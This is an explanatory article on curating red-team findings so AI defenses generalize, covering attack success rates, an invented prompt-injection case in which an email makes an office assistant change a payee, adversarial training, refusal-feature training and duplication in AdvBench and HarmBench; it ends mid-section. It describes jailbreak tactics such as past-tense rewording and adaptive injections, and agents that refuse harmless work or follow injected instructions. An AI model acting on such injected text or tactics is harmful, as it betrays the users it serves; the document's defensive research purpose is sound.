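# Curating red-team findings so that defenses generalize beyond the attacks they were built from

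## What is a red-team finding, and what should a defense learn from it?

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking an AI system to find out how it fails. The attackers, called the red team, give their successful attacks to the engineers who build defenses. Someone must first curate these attacks by deciding which to keep, how to describe them, and what a defense should learn from them. A defense can easily learn the wrong thing. Suppose a red team shows that a chatbot gives dangerous instructions when the request comes inside a bedtime story. The engineers may end up with a chatbot that refuses only that story, one that refuses all bedtime stories, including harmless ones, or one that refuses dangerous requests however people present them. All three withstand the original attack, so the engineers can't find out which one they have built by rerunning that attack.

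The term "red team" comes from military war-gaming, in which a red team played the enemy and looked for holes in its own side's plans. Cybersecurity adopted the practice as simulated break-ins, as Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) recount in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) is an early and unusually detailed account of red teaming large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, described red teaming as probing a model for harmful outputs and then updating the model to avoid them. They paid 324 crowdworkers to chat with AI assistants and make them behave badly. At each turn, a worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers used these choices to train a model that scores replies for harmlessness,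 then used the scores to build safer assistants.

Anthropic also released 38,961 of the attacks, and the collection had faults that curators still deal with. About 50 of the workers wrote roughly 80% of it. Some workers reused one template and swapped words in it, which let them finish more tasks and earn more. The released data also lacked a successful type of attack that Anthropic's own staff found through informal testing, in which the model plays a malevolent character.

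### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and attack success

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to talk the model past its own rules, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) describes prompt injection as a third party slipping instructions into a web page, product review, email or other material that the AI reads while working for somebody else. Injection matters most for agents, meaning AI systems that take actions such as sending messages or making purchases. The two attacks also call for different defenses, because a jailbreak usually seeks something the model should refuse to anyone, while an injection may seek an ordinary action, like paying a bill, that is wrong only because a third party requested it.

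The standard measure for both is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that succeed against a given system. A person or a program has to judge whether each attempt succeeded, so the ASR depends partly on the judge. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They then used eight evaluators from those papers to score the same 1,040 responses, which two older Llama models from Meta had produced under one automated jailbreak method. The evaluators were a list of refusal phrases, three classifiers, and four prompts that have a language model act as judge. For one of the models, Llama-3, the evaluators' ASRs ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator's was 5.0%.

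The evaluators disagreed about most of the attacks worth keeping. All eight rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses and all eight accepted 10, but they split on the remaining 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes in the human labels. One person did all of this labeling, so the 48 are a reference point and not the truth, but Ganguli and colleagues had already found that multiple human raters also disagree about success. On a statistic where 1 means perfect agreement, their four raters reached 0.32 when they scored success on a five-point scale, and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scores to yes or no.

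Whether an attack succeeds also depends partly on chance, because a language model's output varies from run to run. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an injection that outside researchers had reported to the company and gives its success rate in testing as 50%, so a single attempt would be weak evidence of how well it works.

A defense can also easily get a low ASR by refusing everything. Over-refusal, which means blocking or refusing harmless requests because they resemble attacks, appeared early. Anthropic's crowdworkers had the most trouble with assistants that generated sixteen replies and kept the least harmful, and the researchers noticed that these assistants tended to be harmless by being evasive. Guard classifiers, separate models that screen inputs or outputs for attacks and harmful content, can fail in a similar way. In Wan and colleagues'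 comparison of evaluators, OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged 34 Llama-3 responses that the human annotator had not counted as harmful. The refusal-phrase list identified 32 of these as refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The classifier had apparently reacted to the subject, as a defense does when it has learned little beyond the vocabulary of attacks.

### What the record of a finding holds

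A finding is a record of a case in which a red team made an AI system fail, including the input, output and context. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists what OpenAI commonly asks its outside red teamers to provide: the prompt and the model's response, or the whole conversation; a category; a risk level; and notes on how the tester chose that level. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which describes the practice of Microsoft's red team, adds a distinction useful to defenders between the attacker's techniques, the weakness in the system that lets them work, and the resulting impact. An attack may exploit several weaknesses, each of which may need more than one remedy.

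The following example of such a record is invented. A company gives its staff an AI office assistant with access to email and accounting software. An employee asks the assistant to process the week's invoices. One email, apparently from a supplier, contains instructions to change the payee on the supplier's account. The assistant changes it, and the next payment goes to a stranger.

| Field | In the payee case | What the defender needs it for |
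|---|---|---|
| Input | The supplier's email and the employee's request | Replaying the attack |
| Output | The assistant's reply and the log of its actions | Judging success, and judging it again later under another criterion |
| Payload (what the attacker wants) | A changed payee | Telling the goal apart from the method |
| Tactic (how the attack gets the payload accepted) | The text claims an authority that its writer lacks | Finding other attacks that work in the same way |
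| System version | Model, version, system prompt, connected tools, access channel | Reproducing the failure, and noticing when it is out of date |
| Severity | High: the money may be hard to recover | Deciding what to fix first |
| Intended behavior | The assistant processes the invoices, leaves the payee alone and tells the employee about the request | Catching over-refusal |

Each finding should record payload and tactic in separate fields because a defense can learn to detect either one. If a team trains a guard classifier on twenty emails that all use false authority to try to change a payee, the classifier may learn to flag mentions of new bank details. It will then flag emails from honest suppliers who have switched banks and miss an email that uses the same false authority to ask for the payroll file.

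Red-team findings often omit the system version. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products, with forms that had between 7 and 53 fields. AI developers told the researchers that to fix a problem they need to know the model, its version, the access channel and the location, since the same model may be used in a website, a programming interface and another company's product. Most of the forms asked for the model's name but left the other details to free text or didn't ask for them. Ahmad and colleagues also warn that a risk found in one round of red teaming may no longer exist in an updated system. Without a version number, nobody can tell whether a finding is out of date.

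Deciding on the intended behavior can take some debate. According to the same OpenAI paper, a key difficulty after a campaign is working out which examples fall under an existing policy and whether they violate it. Where no policy applies, the team has to write one or change what it wants the model to do. Until it does, it can't say what a defense should learn from the transcript.

### Where the lesson can go

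The most thorough use of a finding is to train the model on it, so that the model itself behaves differently. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes this for an agent that operates a web browser. The company trained a second AI to attack the agent and to learn from its own failures. In one successful attack, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and released it to all users. It also used records of the attacks to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context, and safeguards elsewhere in the product. The post is good evidence of how findings can be used, but it gives no ASR from before and after these changes, so it doesn't show how far the resulting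 defenses generalize.

Other uses of a finding take less work. Engineers can add the attack to the training data of a guard classifier, or add a sentence to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of every conversation. They can write a monitoring rule that raises an alarm whenever the assistant changes a payee shortly after opening an email from outside the company. Or they can turn the finding into a regression test, which reruns an old failure after every change to the system to see whether it has come back. Ahmad and colleagues recommend repeatable tests like this to get more out of expensive human red teaming. Each test should run the attack several times. If an attack works half the time, a single rerun will pass in half of all cases with no fix at all, but five reruns will all pass by luck only about 3% of the time.

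Some lessons apply to the system around the model. In its 2026 post, OpenAI argues that the most effective real-world injections now resemble con artists' tricks. Filters that classify inputs as malicious or normal do not usually catch them, because detecting such a text is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI therefore also limits what a deceived agent can do, for instance by asking the user before the agent sends information from the conversation to a third party. In the payee case, the accounts software could require the employee to confirm every change of payee. This safeguard works the same way whatever the email says, but it covers only changes of payee.

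### Five levels at which to state the lesson

Whatever its destination, the lesson has to say what the defense should stop, and the payee case allows at least five answers.

At the level of the **exact string**, the lesson is to block any email that matches this one character for character. A simple matching rule can do that, but an attacker gets around it by changing a word.

At the **paraphrase** level, the defense stops emails that give the assistant the same instruction in other words or in another language, but the attacker can still ask for something else.

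The **tactic** is the false claim of authority. A defense that has learned this tactic does not act on text posing as an order from the supplier's accounts department, the finance director, or the company that runs the assistant. The payload doesn't matter, so the assistant should reject a fake order to send copies of tax documents just as it would reject one to add a new payee.

An **attack family** is a group of attacks that share a tactic or a route into the system. Here it is more useful to group by route, so the family is all attacks that arrive inside an email. Some of these don't involve a claim of authority, and may instead appeal to an emergency or be disguised as part of the employee's own request.

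The **principle** is that text the assistant reads cannot authorize an action on the user's behalf. Because it isn't specific to payees or emails, it also covers calendar invitations, shared documents and web pages. The assistant doesn't have to detect malice either, because a notice of new bank details cannot authorize the change whether it comes from an honest supplier or a fraudster. The assistant tells the employee about the notice and the employee decides, so legitimate changes can still go through.

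OpenAI included a version of this principle in the first edition of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the passage in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. File attachments and tool outputs count as untrusted data by default, and the model must treat any instructions inside them as "information rather than instructions". The rule is part of the chain of command, which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a way to settle conflicts between instructions by giving each one a level of authority.

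The principle has limits. To pay an invoice, the assistant must take the amount and account number from a document that an outsider wrote, so outside text shapes the action even when it cannot authorize it. Users can also give an agent too much authority. In both of its 2025 posts, OpenAI advises people against telling an agent to review their emails and take whatever action is needed, because such a broad instruction makes it easier for hidden instructions to mislead the agent. Finally, a model may not follow the principle just because engineers have written it down, so they need to measure whether it does.

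### The transfer gap

Memorization, in the sense that matters here, means that a defense stops the attacks it was built from but not others that work in the same way. Transfer means that it also stops attacks that nobody used to build it. Since "other attacks" can mean anything from a reworded email to an entirely new trick, a claim of transfer has to say how different they were. The transfer gap puts a number on each level:

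*transfer gap at a level = ASR on unseen attacks at that level − ASR on the attacks used to build the defense*

Both rates are measured on the system after the fix. Suppose the company in the payee case collects some injected emails, builds a defense from them and tests it. All the figures below are invented.

| Attacks in the test | ASR before the fix | ASR after the fix | Transfer gap |
|---|---|---|---|
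| The same strings | 60% | 0% | (baseline) |
| Paraphrases of them | 60% | 5% | 5 points |
| Same tactic, new payloads | 60% | 20% | 20 points |
| New tactics | 60% | 55% | 55 points |

The defense has learned the wording and its variants well, but the tactic only partly, since it now stops two thirds of the attacks with new payloads that used to work. It has barely reduced the success of attacks that use new tactics. Those attacks test whether the defense has learned the family and the principle, because an assistant that followed the principle would ignore them all. A team that reran only its own strings would miss these gaps and report a complete fix.

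The gap can mislead on its own. A defense that does nothing has a gap of zero, because the ASR stays at 60% in every row. An assistant that refuses to open email also has a gap of zero. Reports should therefore give the gap together with the ASR from before the fix and the rate of over-refusal on harmless messages. The earlier ASR also matters because real sets of attacks will not all start at 60%. If the new tactics had worked 90% of the time before the fix, 55% afterwards would be a respectable result.

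Small gaps call for particular caution. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, changing only the evaluator moved the ASR on identical responses by almost six points, more than the whole gap for paraphrases in the table. The same judge should therefore score both sets of responses used to calculate a gap. Sample size also matters, since one email is 5% of a test with 20 paraphrases. The result can also depend on who writes the unseen attacks and whether they may adapt them to the defense.

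### When a narrow patch is worth shipping

The narrow fix is still useful, because attackers copy. Longpre and colleagues note that many jailbreaks end up on social media, where anyone can copy them word for word. Against someone who pastes in a known string, the hypothetical patch above cuts the ASR from 60% to zero. An exact match also blocks almost nothing harmless, unlike a hastily trained classifier, and it is quick to deploy. OpenAI says it runs automated monitors alongside safety training because they "can be updated rapidly" when a new attack comes to light. If the email with the false payee is going round a company's suppliers today, blocking it this afternoon helps more than a better-trained assistant next month.

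Security teams make the same trade-off when they block an indicator, a concrete trace of an attack such as a file hash, knowing that the attacker can easily replace it (it sits at the bottom of what they call the Pyramid of Pain). The problem arises when someone then marks the finding as fixed and the team stops working on it. Recording it as "paraphrase blocked, tactic still open" takes a few seconds and keeps the case on the team's list of open work.

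## Does adversarial training teach a class of attacks or only the attacks it used?

Adversarial training means attacking a model while it learns and training it to respond correctly anyway. This can make the model better at resisting the attacks used in training without making it better at resisting any others.

Much of what researchers know about this problem comes from image classifiers, networks that assign a label to a picture. The attacker changes a picture so slightly that a person may not notice, but the classifier chooses the wrong label. The changed picture is called an adversarial example. Pictures are easier to study than conversations because researchers can state exactly which changes the attacker may make.

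### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single expression:

*min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]*

- *x* is an input, such as a picture, and *y* is its correct label.
- *E* is the average over all the pairs of inputs and labels that the model might meet.
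- *θ* stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
- *δ* is the change that the attacker makes to the input.
- *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make. For pictures, it often contains every change that alters no pixel by more than a small amount, ε.
- *L* is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is.

In the inner maximization, the attacker finds the allowed change that does the most damage to this model on this input. In the outer minimization, the trainer adjusts the parameters so that even the worst change does little damage on average. In practice, the trainer attacks the current model, updates it on the results, and repeats.

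*S* defines the class of attacks that the model should learn to resist. If the loss is small even at the true maximum, no attack in *S* works, however the attacker searches for one, but attacks outside *S* may still work. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits while allowing changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Its accuracy dropped sharply once the changes slightly exceeded that limit.

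Trainers usually can't compute the true maximum for networks of substantial size, so they approximate it with an attack method. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) works out whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the loss, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction in a single step. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recalculates the direction after each one, so it usually finds more damaging changes. Training on a file of red-team findings is a much cruder approximation, because it replaces the maximum with a fixed list of attacks that may have been aimed at an older version of the model.

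### What image classifiers learned from weak attacks

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and trained a digit classifier on examples it generated. This training cut that kind of network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The attack was weak, but the researchers kept it current by regenerating the examples throughout training. Networks trained on pictures with random noise of similar size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM examples. Varying the training pictures therefore did almost nothing unless the variations included the changes that caused errors.

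All of these figures come from tests with the same one-step method, FGSM. Mądry and colleagues tested with a stronger method, PGD, and found that networks trained on FGSM had no resistance to it when large changes were allowed. FGSM produces such a narrow range of examples that a network can overfit to them, so that what it learns doesn't carry over to anything else.

Training on PGD worked better. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a PGD-trained network labeled 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 45.8% under a longer PGD attack than the one used in training, and 46.8% under an attack that used a different loss function. Training on the strong method protected against weaker and similar ones, though the network still mislabeled more than half of the pictures under the last two attacks. Capacity also mattered, because some small networks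 trained on PGD ended up giving every picture the same label, much as a chatbot can become safe by refusing everything.

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* how training on a one-step attack can go wrong. A network can lower its loss on such attacks by becoming robust, or by reshaping its loss surface so that a single step no longer finds the input changes that fool it, even though they still exist.

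On Inception v3, a large image classifier, one-step adversarial training reduced the error rate from 69.6% to 26.6% against attacks computed on the network itself, but only from 43.8% to 36.3% against attacks computed on a different network, Inception v4. The trained network therefore did worse against an attacker without access to its internals than against one with access. These rates include images the network would have misclassified without an attack. The same thing could happen with an automated red-teaming tool. If its attack success rate falls after retraining, the model may have become safer, or the tool may have become worse at attacking this particular model. Attacks developed on other models help distinguish the two.

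Ensemble adversarial training, the remedy that Tramèr and colleagues proposed, adds examples computed on other, fixed networks. The network being trained can't weaken those attacks, because they don't depend on its parameters. One of the resulting models won the first round of a 2017 competition in which other teams attacked it without seeing its parameters. The theoretical guarantee bounds the error on a future attacker's examples only if that attacker is not much stronger, on average, than the ones used in training. Mądry and colleagues report that PGD reliably beats such networks when the attacker knows their parameters. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review, reports that even a one-step attack succeeds if it starts with a small random move.

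### Overfitting to a method and overfitting to examples

*Fast is better than free* (2020) describes runs of one-step (FGSM) training in which accuracy under PGD, a multi-step attack, suddenly fell to 0%, even on the training images. The paper calls this catastrophic overfitting. In a later comparison, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM training ended with 0.00% accuracy under attack and PGD training with 50.48%. Trainers can partly rescue such a run by checking PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopping when it collapses.

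Starting each one-step attack from a random point also helps. One hypothesis was that the random start makes the training attacks more diverse. The later study instead attributes the benefit to the random start making the changes smaller on average, because one-step attacks are more accurate over short distances. With larger allowed changes, accuracy under attack was still only 22.24% with random starts, compared with 30.65% for PGD training. It is worth checking for a simpler explanation before crediting a defense's success to the variety of its training attacks.

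Robust overfitting is slower and has a different cause. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) shows that after a certain point, more adversarial training lowers the loss on attacked training pictures but raises it on attacked test pictures, even though the attack method is the same. In one CIFAR-10 experiment, using an earlier version of the network reduced the error on attacked test pictures from 31.1% to 28.4%.

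The two problems need different tests:

| | Overfitting to one attack method | Overfitting to the training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Name in image research | Catastrophic overfitting | Robust overfitting |
| What gets through | A stronger method, even on the training pictures | The same method on new pictures |
| Counterpart in red teaming | The model stops one tactic but not others | The model stops recorded findings but not new ones that use the same tactic |
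| Test that reveals it | Leave a whole method or tactic out of training | Leave some findings out of training |

A team that sets aside a random fifth of its findings for testing checks only whether the defense handles new examples of familiar tactics, since every tactic in the test set will probably appear in the training data as well. This gap is common in research on language models. According to *CHASE* (2026), earlier adversarial training methods have typically used the same attack family for training and evaluation. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues instead tuned their attacks to each of 12 published defenses and bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time.

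### Refusal training and the past tense

*S* is much harder to specify for language models. It would have to include every text that makes the same harmful request, in any wording, language or style, and nobody can list them all. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) attributes poor generalization to this diversity, which a small dataset can't cover, and to the large number of examples that robust learning needs.

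Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that simply putting harmful requests in the past tense could get past the refusal training of models of that time. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, made up to 20 attempts per request, and counted a success if any reply was unsafe. With GPT-4 as the judge, the attack success rate against GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88%. Some of that increase came from the repeated attempts, but a single attempt reached 57%. With two other judges, the final figures were 65% and 73%. Rewriting requests in the future tense was less effective, at 61%.

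One of the models, R2D2, had been adversarially trained against GCG, a program that searches for strings of characters to append to a request. An ordinary change of grammar raised the attack success rate against R2D2 from 23% to 98%, so resistance to odd-looking strings did not protect it from that change. However, the experiment didn't include the same model without adversarial training, so it can't show whether the training helped a little.

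Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix the problem in GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it (training it further) on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal. They mixed in ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything, and tested it on the other 50 requests. Before fine-tuning, the past-tense ASR was 74% and the model refused 3% of harmless but borderline requests. When refusals made up 2% of the training data, the ASR fell to 24% and the model refused 6% of the borderline requests. With 5% refusals, those figures were 0% and 22%, and with 30% they were 0% and 61%.

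This is transfer across payloads, since the model had not trained on the 50 test requests and so must have learned more than a list of forbidden questions. The experiment doesn't show transfer to new tactics, because the researchers tested the fine-tuned models only on direct and past-tense requests. It also doesn't show how well the model distinguishes an attack from an honest question about history. The borderline requests matched the harmful ones by topic, and the researchers didn't separately test harmless past-tense questions, which are the most likely to be wrongly refused.

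Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusal training missed requests in the past tense because models represent tenses differently, whereas they represent a request in much the same way in any language. They cite studies in which refusal training carried over from English to other languages, but they didn't test this explanation. If it is right, a curator can't judge how differently a model represents two attacks by how different they look to a person.

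### When generated attacks are all alike

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested using a program to generate more training attacks for prompt injection and found that the attacks tended to be repetitive.

The researchers first measured how well seven existing defenses hold up on AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which an agent handles tasks such as banking and travel. They ran static tests, which use a fixed set of attacks chosen before anyone sees the defense, and adaptive tests, in which the attacker changes the attack in response to the defense. For each defense, they took the attack with the highest success rate. When the agent ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the average of these worst-case rates rose from 21.7% in static tests to 41.8% in adaptive tests. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5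 percentage points.

The static tests covered 420 cases. Adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, so the adaptive tests covered only 40, which the researchers picked because the undefended model was vulnerable to them. Part of the rise may therefore come from the choice of cases. Comparing defenses on the same 40 cases avoids this problem. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen3-4B, averaged over five static and six adaptive attacks. It includes RETA, the defense that He and colleagues propose.

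| Defense | How it works | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| PIGuard | A guard classifier screens the text that the agent retrieves | 3.3% | 33.8% |
| MELON | A second run without the user's request checks whether the retrieved text triggers actions | 3.9% | 20.8% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on example injections | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| RETA | Training on varied injections, with reasoning about the user's task | 2.9% | 2.9% |

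PIGuard did very well against static attacks, but against adaptive attacks it did no better than no defense. MetaSecAlign kept much more of its benefit against adaptive attacks, so training on examples did transfer to some extent.

He and colleagues then added generated attacks to a training set of fixed ones. The generator was a language model that was rewarded when the agent carried out the injected task and still finished the user's. Once the generator found an approach that worked, the reward reinforced that approach, and its attacks clustered around two templates. After training on them, the agent was better at resisting similar attacks, but the success rate of one unseen attack family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. An adaptive attacker still succeeded 40.0% of the time.

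After training, the average attack success rate across all five unseen static families fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the adaptive attacker's fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the training failed to improve robustness to unseen strategies. Two of the five families share names with the templates on which the generated attacks had clustered, which may account for much of the improvement in the static average. Training also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed with no attack present, from 61.9% to 49.5%.

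RETA changes both the attacks and what the agent learns from them. Its attack generator earns an extra reward for strategies unlike those it has already used. A language model describes the strategy behind each attack, and the system checks how well a running dictionary of earlier strategies accounts for that description. Because the system compares strategies, a reworded attack earns little of this reward.

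The defending agent learns to write out a check before each action. It must identify any retrieved text meant to redirect it and confirm that the planned action follows from the user's request alone. In the payee case, changing a supplier's account details does not follow from a request to process invoices, however the email is worded. Training rewards the agent for ignoring the injected task, finishing the user's task and reasoning properly.

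A comparison of partial versions of the method suggests that most of the improvement came from the generated training attacks. An agent trained only on fixed attacks had an ASR of 26.0% on unseen static families and 50.0% against the hardest adaptive attack. With the generated attacks, these fell to 4.2% and 17.5%, and the complete method reduced them to 2.9% and 7.5%. The evidence for the diversity reward is weaker, because the runs with and without it started far apart and finished only five points apart. The ASR of one unseen family fell from 50% to 20% in the run with the reward and rose from 20% to 25% in the run without it.

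RETA also lowered static ASR on two other sets of tests with different tasks and tools, from 58.6% and 55.4% without a defense to 9.1% and 0.1%. But no people attacked it, both models were small, and with 40 adaptive cases, each successful attack raises the ASR by 2.5 percentage points. Under adaptive attack, the RETA agent completed the user's task 55.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for MetaSecAlign. Some of the RETA agent's failures came from refusing to use outside information that the task required. In others, the agent correctly described the injected instruction as untrustworthy and then followed it.

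### Training on internal activations

Instead of collecting attack texts, a trainer can directly alter a language model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model processes a text. The trainer then teaches the model to behave safely despite the change. Attacks with very different wording may affect the activations in similar ways, so this training could cover attacks that nobody has written yet.

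The idea is old. Goodfellow and colleagues tried altering the inner layers of image classifiers and found that some networks simply made their activations very large, so that a change of fixed size hardly mattered. Latent adversarial training applies the idea to language models, as in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective in this form:

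*min over θ of max over δ of [ L(g(f(x) + δ), y) − L(g(f(x) + δ), ỹ) ]*

Here *f* is the part of the model before *δ* is applied and *g* is the part after it, so *δ* now changes activations instead of the input. The attacker looks for a *δ*, within a size limit, that makes the harmful reply *ỹ* more likely and the harmless reply *y* less likely, and training adjusts the model to do the opposite. In that study, the attacker takes 16 small steps to find each *δ* and applies it at four points in the model.

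Refusal-feature adversarial training skips the search for attacks. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) builds on earlier evidence that models' refusals depend on a single direction in their activations. The researchers found this direction by subtracting the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Four quite different kinds of jailbreak all shifted the activations away from refusal along this direction. When the researchers restored the original value, the attacks mostly stopped working, which is good evidence that the shift helps cause the failure. In training, they remove this direction from the activations for some of the harmful requests and teach the model to refuse anyway, recalculating the direction as the model changes.

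The table shows the results for Mistral-7B. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite requests, AutoDAN repeatedly varies prompts and keeps the most successful ones, and the templates are jailbreaks that people wrote and shared. The last column gives the share of harmless but risky-sounding requests that the model answered.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human templates | Harmless requests answered |
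|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 92.4% |
| Plain refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 88.4% |
| R2D2 (trained on GCG) | 22.7% | 39.5% | 27.4% | 19.2% | 80.0% |
| Refusal-feature training | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 88.4% |

Plain refusal training, which uses no attacks, is a fairer baseline for R2D2 than the untrained model, against which R2D2 seems to transfer to everything. Compared with plain refusal training, R2D2 is 35 points better on GCG, the attack it trained on, and 23 points better on AutoDAN, but only four points better on PAIR and slightly worse on the human templates. Refusal-feature training beats plain refusal training on all four. It also takes far less compute than R2D2, needing 1.5 forward passes through the model for every one in ordinary fine-tuning, while R2D2 needs about 2,566. Refusal-feature training's score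 on harmless requests may be slightly too high, because its training data included 150 other requests from the same benchmark.

On another model, Llama-3-8B, Yu and colleagues could also compare refusal-feature training with latent adversarial training, and neither was clearly better against attacks written as text. Latent adversarial training had a lower attack success rate against GCG (9.1% versus 13.3%) but a higher one against PAIR (20.7% versus 11.5%).

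*AttentionSwitch* (2026), a more recent defense that works inside the model, suggests that the choice of training attacks can matter surprisingly little. It adjusts selected attention heads, the components that let a model relate different parts of a text. It rejected 96.6% of attacks on average when trained on three families of harmful examples. When trained only on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, it rejected 96.4%, and over-refusal stayed at about 10%. This is the best evidence here that a defense can generalize to a class of attacks after training on few of them, although one family could still get through despite the high average.

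Adversarial training on activations still has a coverage problem. A limit on the size of *δ* doesn't correspond to any set of texts a person could describe, so a developer can't say which attacks the training covers. *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026) identifies the narrow range of harmful behavior in the training samples as a basic weakness of latent adversarial training. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues report that experienced human red teamers conversing with a model trained this way succeeded on 75.4% of harmful requests, while six automated attacks combined succeeded on 10.0%.

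Yu and colleagues also found that many of the attacks that still beat their method led the model to answer in a language other than English or in very informal English. They had calculated the refusal direction from ordinary English instructions, and they recommend using a more varied set. Their method needs no jailbreaks for training, but it still depends on the choice of requests.

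## How repetitive are red-team datasets, and which duplicates should be removed?

A dataset of 500 red-team attacks may contain far fewer than 500 different attacks. Some entries differ by a single word, and some ask for the same thing in the same kind of sentence. A defense trained on such a dataset learns mostly about whatever the dataset repeats, and a test that uses it counts the same success or failure many times. Curators therefore look for duplicates, which is difficult because attacks with nearly the same text can teach a defense different things, and the same attack can appear in almost entirely different words.

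### An audit of AdvBench and HarmBench

The most detailed public evidence on repetition is about AdvBench, a list of 520 harmful requests from 2023, and HarmBench, a 2024 collection that includes 200 standard text requests. Researchers use both to check whether models refuse. Their prompts ask outright for something harmful, so they contain a payload but no tactic.

Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, measured repetition with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers. For every pair of prompts in each dataset, they calculated the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. They counted a prompt as duplicated if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a chosen threshold. There is no standard threshold, so they tried values from 0.7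 to 0.99. For comparison, they ran the same test on random samples of the same sizes from GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Dataset | Similarity threshold | Prompts with at least one match |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520) | 0.85 | about 89% |
| AdvBench (520) | 0.95 | over 45% |
| AdvBench (520) | 0.99 | over 11% |
| GSM8K sample (520) | 0.85 | about 6% |
| HarmBench (200) | 0.85 | 16% |
| HarmBench (200) | 0.90 | about 15% |
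| GSM8K sample (200) | 0.85 | 3.5% |

AdvBench's duplicate rate can be 11% or 89% depending on the similarity threshold, so a rate reported without its threshold means little. The comparison with GSM8K is more informative because it holds the threshold and sample size fixed, but it is still not quite fair. AdvBench prompts share a purpose and often an opening phrase, which can raise similarity scores even when the goals differ. Golchin and Wetter chose an embedding model that should reduce this effect, and they show examples of matched prompts that do have the same goal.

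For their own experiments they used a threshold of 0.9 and kept one random prompt from each group of duplicates, which left 207 of AdvBench's 520 prompts. This count differs from the one in the table because a group of five duplicates adds five prompts to the duplicate rate but loses only four when the extras are removed. The HarmBench figures seem inconsistent, since about 15% of its prompts had a match at 0.9, yet the paper also reports that all 200 remained after deduplication at that threshold. HarmBench is clearly less repetitive than AdvBench, but its exact duplicate rate is uncertain.

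The vocabulary is repetitive too. Golchin and Wetter found that the most frequent words and phrases in the two lists combined included an unusual number of alarming ones, such as "steal", "hack" and "without getting caught". People with bad intentions rarely state them so openly. When the researchers reworded the requests to remove such language but keep the goal, models that had refused most of the originals complied with most of the new versions.

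AdvBench may be repetitive partly because of how it was made. According to *UnifiedBench* (de Sá, de Senna and colleagues, 2026), its creators showed a language model five examples at a time and had it write more. A model that continues a list of examples tends to copy their form.

### How repetition spreads from one dataset to the next

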